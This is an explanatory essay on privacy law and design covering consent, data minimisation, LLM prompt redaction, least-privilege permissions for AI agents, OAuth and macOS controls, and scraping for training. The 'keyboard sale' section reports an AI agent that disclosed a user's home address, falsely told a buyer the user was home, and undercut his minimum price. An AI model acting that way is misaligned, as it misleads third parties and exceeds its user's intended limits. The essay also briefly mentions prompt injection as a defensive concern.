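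Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected in 2019 that doctors do not earn their income by exploiting patients' secrets, whereas some platforms earn theirs by exploiting personal data. The platforms' directors also have obligations to shareholders. A duty of loyalty might be too vague to change such a business, or might require it to stop operating as it does. This objection is strong against relying on loyalty alone, but weaker against a duty that rules out particular betrayals, such as the sale to insurers, which courts can recognise without deciding what a user's best interests are in general.

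In *Murky Consent*, Solove proposes combining the two approaches. He thinks most consent to data use is partly a fiction and should give companies only a weak and limited licence. Companies would have to seek consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to the people whose data they use, and avoid unreasonable risks. This fits the earlier point about surprise, since agreeing to an unread notice does little harm if the law guarantees that nothing outrageous is in it. Treating notices as contracts would not provide that guarantee. In *Privacy as Contract?*, Hartzog and Solove (2026) argue that contract law relies too heavily on the same idea of individual control and mostly lets companies impose their terms.

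The strongest remedy is to forbid certain uses of personal data even when people have agreed to them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as the American company Clearview AI did with billions of photographs. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, call for more "red lines" like this, which nominal consent could not override. American opinion has been shifting the same way. Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, supports a plan by Khan and two former FTC colleagues to regulate privacy without relying on notice and consent, and writes that scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves".

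### In defence of asking

If the law dropped consent and let a regulator decide which uses of data are acceptable, the regulator's judgement would replace people's own judgement of their interests, and people differ. A patient with a rare disease may want to publish her whole genome in the hope of a treatment, while another patient would be horrified by the idea. A ban on publishing genomes would protect the second patient by overriding the first patient's choice. Solove (2013) called this a dilemma because he thought that consent was failing and that the obvious alternative was paternalistic. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes consent as indispensable to a legal order that values autonomy, while documenting growing doubts about whether it works.

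The paternalism objection is reasonable when the data are mainly about the person who shares them and she understands what she is doing. It is much weaker when the data are about her colleagues, because she never had the authority to consent for them, and overriding her choice about their secrets is not paternalism. Regulators also affect the outcome under notice and choice, since lawmakers who let silence count as agreement have already decided what happens to the large majority who do nothing. A rule that protects data by default and lets people opt in to other uses would still allow someone to publish her own genome.

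Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* for keeping consent but requiring companies to show that people understood what they agreed to. Ma and colleagues' experiment tested this idea, with mixed results. Of the parents who failed the quiz, reviewed the policy and tried again, between 18% and 34% passed, depending on the format. In the most demanding format, 44% of parents found the process a burden. A quiz is reasonable before a parent hands over a child's data for years, but nobody could take one for each of the 1,462 websites in McDonald and Cranor's estimate. The legal scholar Corren argues that regulators should count the burden that consent decisions place on individuals, as they already count the burden that rules place on companies.

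There may be reason to ask for consent only when a decision is rare, important and mostly about the person answering, such as joining a medical study or giving an AI company a recording of one's voice. For the hundreds of smaller decisions, privacy protections would have to work without anybody's attention, most directly by having the system collect less data.

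## How much personal data does a system need?

Data minimisation is the rule that a system should collect, use and keep only the personal data its purpose requires. It puts the burden on whoever builds the system, so unlike consent it can protect people who never read a privacy notice, including users' friends and colleagues who never saw one. Data that were never collected cannot be leaked or put to a new use years later. The difficulty is working out what a purpose requires.

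### From five questions to a legal rule

The rule began as advice from the HEW committee. The committee's five principles of 1973 set no limit on collection, but it also wrote questions for anyone proposing a new system of records. It asked what purposes the data would serve, and how the builders might achieve them without collecting the data. If officials would use the system to make decisions about individuals, the committee asked whether it held only the items those decisions required. It also asked whether the builders had to store data in a form that identified people, and whether the expected uses justified keeping the data as long as planned.

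The committee called these "cautionary observations" and doubted that anyone could write general criteria for when to set up a system. It had found systems with no clearly defined purpose, and thought that honest answers might stop some of them and shrink others. But the builders would judge their own answers, and the committee attached no penalty to a bad one.

Some of this became international policy in the OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980). The OECD's members, mostly rich countries, wanted similar privacy laws partly so that data could keep crossing borders. Under the guidelines, which the OECD (2013) later amended, organisations should limit the personal data they collect, though the guidelines do not specify the limits. The data should be relevant to the purposes for which an organisation will use them, and the organisation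 should specify those purposes by the time it collects the data. It may not use the data for an incompatible purpose unless the data subject consents or the law authorises it.

The GDPR turned the principle into a duty. Under Article 5, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate requirements. An online shop that asks for a date of birth in order to recommend products is probably collecting irrelevant data, unless the recommendations depend on age or birthday. A company that could get similarly good results with less data is holding more than is necessary. Adequacy can require more data, because a company with too little may make inaccurate or unfair decisions.

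The European Commission illustrates the rule with a car-sharing company, which may need a customer's name, address and credit card number, and perhaps to know whether the customer has a disability, but not the customer's racial origin. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* permits an organisation to use personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. This test is close to the HEW committee's question about doing without the data, but regulators can now penalise organisations that fail it.

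### Necessary for what?

Nobody can judge whether data are necessary without knowing the purpose, so data minimisation depends on purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose are not used for an incompatible one. A purpose as vague as "improving user experience" could justify collecting nearly any fact about a customer. Biega and colleagues think such statements are generally too vague for the GDPR, and they question whether personalisation can count as a purpose at all.

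Purpose limitation also stops a company from collecting the minimum data for one purpose and then using it for others. Moor's pizza shop needed his address to deliver a pizza, but it did not need to keep his order on file afterwards. The GDPR makes a wide exception for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, which it treats as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation provides safeguards.

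Once its purpose is precise, a system can need surprisingly little personal data. Suppose a shop may sell wine only to people over 21. It can ask each customer whether she is over 21, or it can ask for her date of birth. Imagine a town of 36,500 people, with about one born on each day of the past century. If the customer says she is over 21, she could be any of about 28,800 people, while her date of birth would narrow that to one, on average. Real ages are not so evenly spread, but the shop would still come close to identifying her without asking her name, and it would have a detail that other companies' files also contain.

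Customers can lie, so the shop may need proof, usually an identity document that shows the date of birth and other personal details. But the shop can look at the document without keeping a copy, and record only that the customer passed the age check. That record never goes out of date, and a customer who fails can try again later. If the shop wants to send a customer a birthday voucher, it needs only the day and month of birth, and she can refuse because this is a new purpose.

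A service that needs more than a yes or no might still manage with an age range. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) proposes building prediction systems this way, so that a company never collects the exact values, even to train the system. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues call this generalisation in *SoK* (2025), a review of minimisation in machine learning. A company can also drop a fact altogether, or collect data about fewer people, which reduces the number at risk from a leak but doesn't protect those whose data it still collects.

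### The smallest data that work

The wine shop can see in advance what it needs. A bank that trains a model to predict which customers will accept an offer usually can't, because the useful patterns only appear once it has looked at the data. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, therefore define minimisation as a search. Picture a table *X* with a row for each person and a column for each fact. A second table, *B*, has the same shape and marks each entry as kept or removed. The task is to

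minimise the number of kept entries in *B*, subject to *J*(*θ*_B) − *J*(*θ*) ≤ *α*.

Here *θ* is the model trained on the whole table, *θ*_B is the model trained only on the kept entries, *J* is a model's average error on the full original data, and *α* is the increase in error that the bank will accept. The definition applies to single entries rather than whole columns because a fact such as medical history might matter for one person's loan application but not for another's.

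Nobody can solve this problem exactly at a realistic size. A table of ten people and ten facts has 2^100 possible subsets, and checking each one means training a model, so researchers use approximate methods. More awkwardly, *J* requires the full data, so the bank has to collect everything to find out what it didn't need. One way round this is to learn which facts are needed from a limited group, then ask everybody else for less.

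Biega and colleagues used that arrangement in an early test on film recommendations. They took about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films, gave the system all the ratings from 70% of them and only a few from each of the others, and measured how well it predicted the ratings it had not seen. One common method, which looks for people with similar tastes, had an average error of 0.915 with full data, on a scale from half a star to five stars. The error rose to 0.963 with 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, which meant withholding 79% of a person's data on average, and to 1.062 with a single rating, which meant withholding 99%. For another method, which summarises each person's taste in 30 numbers, the error rose from 0.818 with full data to 0.828 with 15 ratings and 0.876 with one.

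Film ratings make it look easier than it is to manage with little data. Three middling scores accounted for 61% of all the ratings, so a system that guesses near the middle is seldom far wrong. For the method based on similar people, using the 15 films that most other users had rated gave an error of 0.935, which was lower than the error from 15 random films. Profiles made of widely watched films were also harder to trace to one person than profiles made of someone's favourites, so in this case choosing better films to ask about improved both the service and privacy.

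The averages hid large losses for some people. Biega and colleagues distinguish *global* minimisation, which keeps the average loss within the margin, from *per-user* minimisation, which keeps each person's loss within it. The per-user standard allows much less data to be removed. It was also hard to predict who would lose. For the method based on similar people, six characteristics, including how many films someone had rated and how unusual their tastes were, explained at most about a tenth of the differences. Users with the lowest error on full data tended to see the largest increases, which seems to contradict Biega and colleagues' suggestion that the people a system already serves badly would suffer most.

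### When too little data does harm

Errors from using too little data are more serious in medicine than in film recommendations. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, 200 of them from a small ethnic group, and trains a model to detect a disease. To use less data, it keeps a random 5% of the records, which leaves about 10 patients from the group. If the model's error rate then rises from 10% to 30% for that group and stays the same for everyone else, the overall error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, so a hospital that accepted an overall rise of up to two points would still approve the model.

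The obvious remedy is to apply the margin to each group separately, which may require more data about small groups than about large ones. Biega and colleagues think the legal requirement of adequacy can call for this. The hospital also has to know which group each person belongs to. Likewise, the European Commission's car-sharing company cannot check whether its fraud software turns away more customers of one race unless it has data on racial origin. It could ask volunteers for this information and store the answers apart from their accounts, which would limit the amount of extra data and restrict its use to testing.

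If the hospital discards redundant records instead of random ones, small groups may be more exposed in a leak. Ganesh and colleagues expect a method that looks for redundant data to remove mostly records that resemble the majority, because the model can learn the same thing from many others, and to keep the unusual ones. Discarding records at random may instead give small groups a worse service.

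### Are minimised data private?

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether smaller data sets are safer. They first removed entries from the records of 11,162 bank customers. The best method kept 18.75% of the entries with a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% with a 5% drop. They then ran the method five times on the same records with different random settings, keeping a quarter of the entries each time. No two of the data sets overlapped by more than 25.51%. This is awkward for the law, because many different quarters of the data were sufficient and hardly any particular entry was necessary. If a customer asks why the bank kept her age and deleted her neighbour's, the only reason may be chance.

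To test privacy, the researchers imagined a thief who steals the minimised data and already has other information about the people in it. They cut a set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits to about 20% of the data and measured how well the thief could match each original image to its reduced version. For most minimisation methods the score stayed close to 1, meaning the right match nearly always came first. Even with half of each image missing, the thief could fill in much of the rest from general knowledge of what digits look like.

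The test was severe because the thief held the complete originals, and pictures of digits are a poor substitute for personal records. On the bank data, the risk fell more nearly in proportion to the amount removed, though not always. But the methods failed because they removed whatever the model did not need, and a fact that is useful to a model can also identify someone. This problem can arise with any records, and removing most of the data does little for privacy if what remains includes something like a telephone number.

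The HEW committee asked separately whether the data were needed and whether they had to identify people, while the legal rule on minimisation deals mainly with need. Ganesh and colleagues combined the two questions by giving each fact a privacy score, so that facts with many distinct values, such as telephone numbers, were removed first. On the digit images, this cut the risk of re-identification by more than half with the same loss of accuracy. The same reasoning favours collecting a yes or no answer about age rather than a date of birth.

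### Personal details in prompts

The data discussed so far have been tables that an organisation holds, but people also type personal details into requests to language models, often hoping for a better answer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how many of these details the answers depended on. They took 315 real requests that contained several kinds of personal information and marked each detail to be kept, blurred or deleted. Blurring turns "New York" into "a city in the U.S." Their program started with the most heavily censored version of a request and restored details step by step until another model judged the answer as good as the answer to the original. Before this comparison, the program put the real details back into the answer, for example by replacing a placeholder in a letter with the recipient's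 name.

With GPT-5, the program could delete 85.7% of the details and blur another 8.6%, and had to keep only 5.7%. With the smallest of the nine models, which has half a billion parameters, it could delete 19.3% and had to keep 69.7%. How much personal data a system needs therefore depends on the model as well as the task. This helps privacy, because the strongest models usually run on a company's computers, where leaving details out does the most good. On medical and legal exam questions, GPT-4.1 could do without 98% of the details, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers used only questions that every model had already answered correctly five times.

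When asked to decide directly, without the search, which details to remove, even strong models kept too much. In particular, they blurred details they could have deleted.

To test which personal details a request needs, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, took 384 requests with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and used a scoring model to compare the answers. When the user wanted a practical task carried out, removing a fact about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 on average, while removing a fact about health raised it by 0.19. When the user wanted a personal conversation, removing a health fact lowered the score by 5.78 on average, and removing a relationship fact lowered it by 2.07. The units have no meaning in themselves, and the 384 requests cover 42 combinations of task and topic,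 so some averages probably rest on few cases. Still, which kind of fact mattered more depended on what the user wanted, and that is hard to reconcile with any fixed list of details that software should always remove.

In practical tasks, replacing a health fact with an invented one was much worse than deleting it, by 14.04 points, because the model then worked from a false premise. In personal conversations, the invented fact did slightly better than deletion. Some facts can also be inferred from others, so removing the statement that someone is a student achieves little if the request still describes her studying for exams.

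Simple filters ignore all this. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) distinguishes leaks, in which a personal detail reaches the model, from over-redaction, in which the filter removes something harmless. In its example, a filter for a service that summarises CVs might mistake the skill "pallet jack" for a person's name. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model preferred the answer to the unredacted request in 78% of 50 cases, and a different judge did so in 75% of 20 cases. The answers came from a small model, so the result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that small models rely more on the details.

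Liu and colleagues instead propose a small model that runs on the user's own device. It works out what the user wants, decides which details in the request to keep, remove or replace, and puts the real ones back into the answer. In the mode that favours quality, a judge rated 86.8% of the answers at least as good as the originals. In the mode that favours privacy, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still got through. That is better than sending everything, but a patient who wants to hide a diagnosis could not rely on it.

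### Does general-purpose AI make the rule unworkable?

Data minimisation suits a system with one job, but a general-purpose language model has many. Staab and colleagues report that critics question whether such models can perform competitively on minimised personal data. The argument has some force. Any sentence might be useful to a model meant to help anyone with anything, and that purpose is hardly more specific than "improving user experience". If the company also wants the best possible model, it will set *α* to zero, and then any text that reduces the error even slightly becomes necessary.

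How much personal data a system needs can be judged task by task, though this works better for using a model than for building one. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, treats the two separately. A person who asks a chatbot to shorten an email has a definite purpose, however many other things the chatbot can do. Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers can measure how much personal data such a request needs, and that it usually needs little.

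Their method measures how much data a request needs, but it does not yet protect privacy. To find the smallest sufficient request, the program compared each answer with the answer to the full request, so the model had already received all the data. A practical system has to guess what is needed beforehand, and the tests of direct guessing and of Liu and colleagues' local model show that current guesses are mediocre. This is a weakness of today's tools and does not show that the question of need has no answer.

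The case against the rule is stronger for training, because training data are useful in bulk. Leaving out one person's posts would make little difference to a model, but leaving out everyone's would make it worse. Under the formal definition, a company can be required to use less text overall even if no particular person can show that her text was unnecessary, just as no particular entry in the bank data was necessary. Some privacy techniques also conflict with each other. Adding noise during training protects individuals, but the company then needs more data for the same quality. Staab and colleagues note that more powerful models may need less information from a user but can leak more of what they trained on.

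The rule can still limit the kind of data. A model learning how people write letters does not need the real telephone number at the top of the page, so a company can remove or replace such details without deciding whose letters to leave out. It also matters who chooses the margin, *α*. The GDPR gives no figure, and California requires collection to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate", which implies that a tiny gain in accuracy does not justify taking a large amount of personal data. If companies set *α* themselves, they can justify nearly any collection by aiming for a slightly better model. A regulator could instead ask them to show how much worse the model would be without a given category of data, such as health forums or children's posts, and then decide whether the difference justifies using it.

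## Who gives an AI agent permission, and how far does it reach?

Data minimisation works best when a system's builders can choose not to collect something. When an AI agent handles tasks in someone's email account, the messages are already there, often going back many years, so the agent instead needs limits on which messages it may open and what it may then do. Computer scientists worked out the basic rules for such limits in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one computer.

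### Who is asking, and what may they do?

Authentication establishes who is asking for access, usually by checking a password, a fingerprint or a code on a phone. Authorisation gives a person or program permission to read or do particular things. A nurse's badge authenticates her at the hospital door, but she needs authorisation to open the drug cupboard. Either can fail without the other. If a thief logs in with a doctor's stolen password, authentication fails and the thief can see everything the doctor may see. If the hospital lets every secretary read every file, patients have little privacy even when the computer identifies each secretary correctly.

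Access control enforces authorisation. At its simplest, it is a table of users, records and rights, and a small table can describe Moor's computerised hospital. The exact rights here are invented, but they follow the pattern he described.

| | Medical history | Psychiatric notes | Bills | Appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | read, write | none | none | read |
| Psychiatrist | read | read, write | none | read, write |
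| Secretary | none | none | none | read, write |
| Billing clerk | none | none | read, write | read |

Most of the privacy protection comes from the cells marked "none". Moor summed up the ideal as "those who need to know do, those who don't don't".

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT, describes two ways to store such a table. The computer can store with each record a list of the people who may open it. Or it can give each user tickets that nobody can forge, and open a record to anyone who presents the right ticket. Removing someone's access is easier with a list, where the computer only has to delete a name. Tickets are harder to take back, because the holder may have copied them or passed them on. AI agents mostly use a modern kind of ticket.

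### Least privilege

The same paper set out design principles for protecting information, and the best known is least privilege. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or mistake. They gave the military rule of "need to know" as an example.

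The principle covers programs as well as people. The psychiatrist in the table may read psychiatric notes, but a program she runs to print her appointments should not be able to. Then, if the program has a fault, the worst it can do is print the wrong appointments. Two of the other principles support this one. A system should start from no access and add permissions, because a designer will soon hear complaints about a missing permission but may never find out about an unnecessary one. The system should also check every access, not only the first.

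Least privilege matters more for an AI agent than for a program that prints appointments. A programmer can read the printing program's code and see what it will do, but what an agent does depends partly on the text it reads, including messages from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. An agent that can read mail but can't send it has fewer ways to leak information if the attack succeeds. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, lists prompt injection among the emerging threats and warns that users become more exposed as they grant agents more permissions.

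### How an agent gets into a mailbox

Apps used to require a person's password to read their email. The password gave an app access to the whole account, including the ability to change the password, and the owner could shut the app out only by changing it first. Most large services now use a standard called OAuth, which lets a person grant some access, such as letting an AI agent look for a flight's booking reference, without sharing the password.

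1. **Request.** The agent's software sends her browser to her mail provider, along with a name for the app and a list of scopes. A scope is a named bundle of rights, such as "read mail" or "send mail".
2. **Sign-in.** She signs in on the provider's own page, so the agent never receives her password. This step is authentication.
3. **Approval.** The provider shows her the scopes, and she accepts or refuses. This step is authorisation.
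4. **Token.** The provider issues an access token, a long string of characters that works as a ticket. The agent's software attaches it to each request, and the provider checks that it is valid and covers what the software is asking for.
5. **Expiry.** An access token often lasts about an hour. The software usually receives a refresh token too, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking her again.
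6. **Withdrawal.** She opens her account settings at the provider and removes the app. The provider then refuses the refresh token, although an access token it has already issued may work until it runs out.

An access token expires quickly, which protects her if a thief copies it. But the permission itself can last for months after she has taken the flight and forgotten about the agent.

### What "read mail" covers

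The errand requires only one message, but the "read mail" permission lets the agent read every message in her account. If she has 30,000 messages from the past twelve years, these include payslips, test results and what her sister wrote during her divorce. The agent can also read every new message until she withdraws the permission.

Permission to read her email can also give a program control of her accounts elsewhere. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, and a program that can read incoming mail could request such a link and use it.

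Scopes are this wide because a provider has to define them in advance for thousands of apps, without knowing what any user will want done. Gmail has a narrower scope that covers only the headers and labels of messages, but a booking reference is often in the body. A provider could in principle offer a scope for "messages from this airline in the past month". An OAuth extension published in 2023 lets an app request rights in about that much detail, such as one payment of a stated amount to a named merchant, but each service has to build support for it.

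For this errand, she could more simply forward the airline's message to the agent, which then gets one message and no token. Forwarding won't work if she wants the agent to handle her inbox while she is on holiday, because she can't know in advance which messages will matter. Companies sell agents largely on the promise of doing big jobs like this, where least privilege is harder to apply than to small errands.

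### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, days after Meta launched its agent Muse, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer named Matt Robb tested it by letting it handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave him Robb's home address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard. Within a day, the buyer was outside Robb's house late at night, and Muse messaged him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was not there and knew nothing about the deal.

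In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on one it already had. Robb later learned that, for the address, Muse had acted on a permission he had given.

He had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, and he had put his pickup address into a template for its replies to prospective buyers. Taken literally, those two acts authorise Muse to send the address to a buyer without asking him.

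Robb expected the agent to check with him before it gave out his address or accepted an offer, whatever he had allowed. That was reasonable, since a friend who had his address and was answering buyers for him would still have told him that someone was coming. "Always allow" can mean "you needn't ask me again whether you may use Marketplace" or "you needn't ask me about anything you do there". Robb seems to have understood it in the first sense, but Muse acted on the second.

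Some of what happened fits neither. Permission to answer buyers does not include permission to tell them falsely that Robb was at home. The buyer had no reason to doubt the message, because it came from Robb's account, which Facebook had authenticated, and the buyer naturally assumed that Robb was writing. A misunderstanding about permissions also does not explain why Muse apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item. Meta acknowledged that error without further comment.

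The address and the minimum price need different remedies. For the address, someone has to clarify what "always allow" means or make the agent ask before disclosing it. Robb's minimum price was already clear, but it was an instruction to a language model, which usually follows instructions and sometimes does not. A separate program could have checked each offer against the minimum and blocked any below it, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by checking every access.

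Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", and said the risk depends on which keys. Robb had given Muse little access, but his Marketplace profile and an address he had typed in himself were enough for it to send a stranger to his door, so narrow permissions would not have been enough to protect him. He and the buyer made amends, but he pointed out that it could have gone far worse at the house of "someone more vulnerable".

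### Taking access back

Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which stops an agent from reading anything new. Ebrahim Bagheri, who teaches at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, told the Associated Press that someone who gives an agent access to a credit card gives it the whole transaction history, which the agent can read in less than a second. The person can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. The 1973 committee had found the same problem with the FBI's arrest reports.

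Withdrawing an agent's permission and deleting its data are therefore separate steps, usually handled by separate companies. The mail provider can refuse the agent's token, but only the company that runs the agent can delete the agent's copies of the mail. Muse and OpenAI's Dots both run on cloud computers. KSL reports that users can turn off memory sharing between Dots and ChatGPT, but that this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. People can ask OpenAI to delete their personal information, though their rights depend on where they live. Meta lets Muse users delete their message history and some other information.

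A user can tell that her mail provider has cut an agent off when the agent next tries to open her inbox and fails, but she can't check whether a company has deleted all her data. Bagheri calls developers' handling of historical data murky. It is therefore safer to grant little access at the start than to grant a lot and rely on withdrawing it.

### Apple's new controls

Tokens and scopes govern an agent that requests messages from a mail provider over the internet. An agent on the user's computer may not need them, because it can open the copies of mail and messages stored there if the operating system allows it. On Macs, the broadest such permission is Full Disk Access.

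Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026) reported on 3 October that Apple planned to let users grant access to system files, mail, messages and browsing history only "with very explicit user action". *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) relays that a single related setting in macOS 27.2 allowed an app to read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app.

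Apple introduced its changes in November, in a test version of macOS 27.3. An app that automates tasks can now have access to Mail, for example, without having access to Messages. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), the default button for Full Disk Access lets the user choose particular folders. To give an app access to everything, the user must instead choose to bypass the system's protections, click a red button for each type of data the app could reach, and enter a password. A warning mark then stays beside the app in the settings. Apple can exempt backup software and assistive technology, which need broad access.

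This puts least privilege into practice by making the narrow choice the easy one. But Tsai, a Mac developer, found important gaps. Users could not let an app read files without also letting it change them. Apps could not tell the system which folders they needed, so users had to work it out, and Apple advised those who were unsure to contact the app's developer. The update also left existing permissions in force, so an agent that had full access in October keeps it.

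Apple has since closed one of these gaps. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026) reports that in the latest test version, the prompt also shows how many emails or messages the app could reach. A user can learn more from that number than from a scope name like "read mail", for example that an agent could open 30,000 messages to find one booking reference.

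### What a permission leaves out

Even a narrow permission seldom records what the access is for. The mail provider's token lets an agent read mail, but it does not record that the woman allowed this so that the agent could find a booking reference. The provider's computers will respond the same way if the agent reads her medical letters to build a profile of her. Moor's tax employee likewise had the same rights after hours as at work. Access control therefore does not fully enforce the legal principle of purpose limitation, because the software restricts the use of data by user, record and action rather than by purpose.

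Tsai quotes a commentator, Jason Anthony Guy, who expects Apple to add a "purpose string" to its new prompts, a line in which the developer explains why the app requests access. This would help the user decide whether to grant it, but nothing in the computer would limit the app to the stated purpose.

A log of what the agent opened would let someone check its access afterwards. A hospital can compare the records a doctor opened with the patients she was treating, and ask her about any others she opened. Jenkins and colleagues think agents need such logs, but point out that the logs are themselves a form of surveillance. A log detailed enough to explain a medical agent's mistake may contain intimate facts about the patient. They suggest keeping logs in layers, so that a regulator or a court can see what it is entitled to see without reading the rest.

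The other limit is that the people who wrote to her gave the agent no permission, even though she may decide who can enter her mailbox. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raises this worry about Muse, whose memory can include a user's friends, family and contacts. Meta responds that Muse learns about a user and the people she deals with from public information and "from what you've chosen to share". That does not answer the objection, because the user is choosing to share facts about somebody else.

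A better defence of the account holder is that people have always let secretaries open their letters, and nobody who writes to a busy lawyer assumes that only the lawyer will read it. If a secretary may read the letter, perhaps a program may too. This argument works when the agent, like a secretary, reads a message in order to deal with it. It is weaker when the agent's company stores the message, keeps a record of the sender, and uses that information for other tasks. A secretary who did that would betray the people who wrote to the employer, even if the employer approved.

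Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act does not adequately protect the contextual integrity of personal data when an agent moves between personal and professional settings. The Act rests on the unstated assumption that an AI system has meaningful boundaries when a company releases it, but an agent's reach changes each time its user connects another account. Most of the Act's duties also apply only to systems classed as high-risk, which may not include an agent that reads someone's email.

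### How often should an agent ask?

An agent can ask its user for permission before each action, once for each task, or once for everything. Suppose a woman sells a bicycle through an agent. Five people enquire and each sends four messages, so the agent has to write 20 replies. One of the five buys it.

| Kind of permission | Decisions the seller makes | What protects her | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
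| Approval for each action | 20, one for each reply | She can stop any message before the agent sends it | She stops reading and approves out of habit |
| Standing permission | 1, when she connects the agent | Only withdrawal, once she notices a problem | One misunderstanding affects every later sale |
| Task-limited permission | 2, the limits at the start and the release of her address at the end | The limits hold while she is not watching | She sets them badly, or the sale needs something they exclude |

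Approval for each action, which Robb thought he had, looks the safest but depends on attention. People who click through cookie banners will click through these requests too. In the bicycle sale, 19 of the 20 replies might be harmless ("yes, it has gears"), and the one containing her address would arrive among them. Jenkins and colleagues add that a person can oversee an agent effectively only if she can understand what is going on and has the power to intervene. An agent may act faster than anyone could review, and its supervisor may see only the final result, long after the step that mattered.

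Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that protection had to be easy to use, or people would not apply it correctly. Apple has added clicks for Mac users who want to grant full access, but it has removed some on devices that employers manage by letting a company combine an app's separate requests into one prompt. Apple claims in its guide for organisations that the combined prompt, when companies use it for websites, resolves "prompt fatigue" and leads to fewer wrong choices. The two policies are consistent if the question is who knows enough to decide. An employer's technical staff can work out once, for everybody, what a payroll app needs, while a person at home has nobody to do this for her.

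A standing permission requires the least effort from the user, and it is sensible for low-risk actions such as checking the weather. Robb's standing permission was a problem because one setting covered both trivial replies and disclosing where he lived.

Task-limited permission is the closest of the three to least privilege, because the access fits the job and ends with it. The seller could allow the agent to discuss this bicycle, at or above this price, until Sunday. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to write the limits. Tsai quotes a programmer, Kevin Grant, who doubts that users understand the consequences of allowing some things and refusing others. Grant thinks an app should present the combinations of permissions it needs in terms that people can follow. If the agent drafts its own limits, they are only as good as its judgement, and the user is again approving something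 she may not read.

The most workable arrangement probably combines permission limited to the task, a separate program that enforces the limits, and a requirement that the agent ask before any step the user can't undo. The agent would then have asked Robb one question, about his address, before the buyer set out. It would still make most of the small decisions itself, so a good deal depends on whether the model chooses well among the things it may do.

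## May AI companies train on what people post and type?

A person can stop an AI agent from reading her new email by withdrawing its access to her mailbox, but she has less control over training. By the time she objects, a company has already used her words to adjust the numbers inside a model, which it may sell for years. Companies train on text from the open web and on their own users' conversations with chatbots. An argument that justifies using one source may not cover the other, because bloggers have made their text public without any agreement with the AI company, while chatbot users have accepted the company's terms but haven't published their conversations.

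### Published for whom?

Web scraping is the automatic copying of web pages in bulk. A program called a crawler saves a page, then follows its links and saves those pages too. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but Pistilli and Trevelin note that the file has no legal force, and that people whose information is scraped get no notice and no chance to refuse.

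Training data collected from the web includes material that people did not mean to make public. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined 0.1% of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned pictures for training image models. The sample contained passports, credit cards and more than 800 job applications. The researchers estimated that the whole collection held hundreds of millions of pictures showing faces or other personal details.

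Defenders of scraping argue that publishing on the open web invites everybody to read, and that nobody needs permission to learn from reading. A journalist may read ten thousand posts about rents and write an article on the housing market. On this view, training is the same activity on a larger scale, since it mostly extracts patterns that belong to no one. They add that asking every author would be impossible in practice, and that requiring it would favour the few companies that can afford licences from large publishers.

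The usual reply is that permission to read a post doesn't cover every later use. Suppose a woman wrote about her blood disorder in 2009, under her own name, on a forum with two hundred regular members. Any stranger could have read the post, but hardly any did, and she could delete it when she changed jobs. In Nissenbaum's terms, a crawler changes both who receives the information and the conditions under which it is passed on. The US Supreme Court protected this kind of obscurity in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record. The separate entries were public in courthouses around the country, but the Court held that collecting them in one file destroyed their "practical obscurity".

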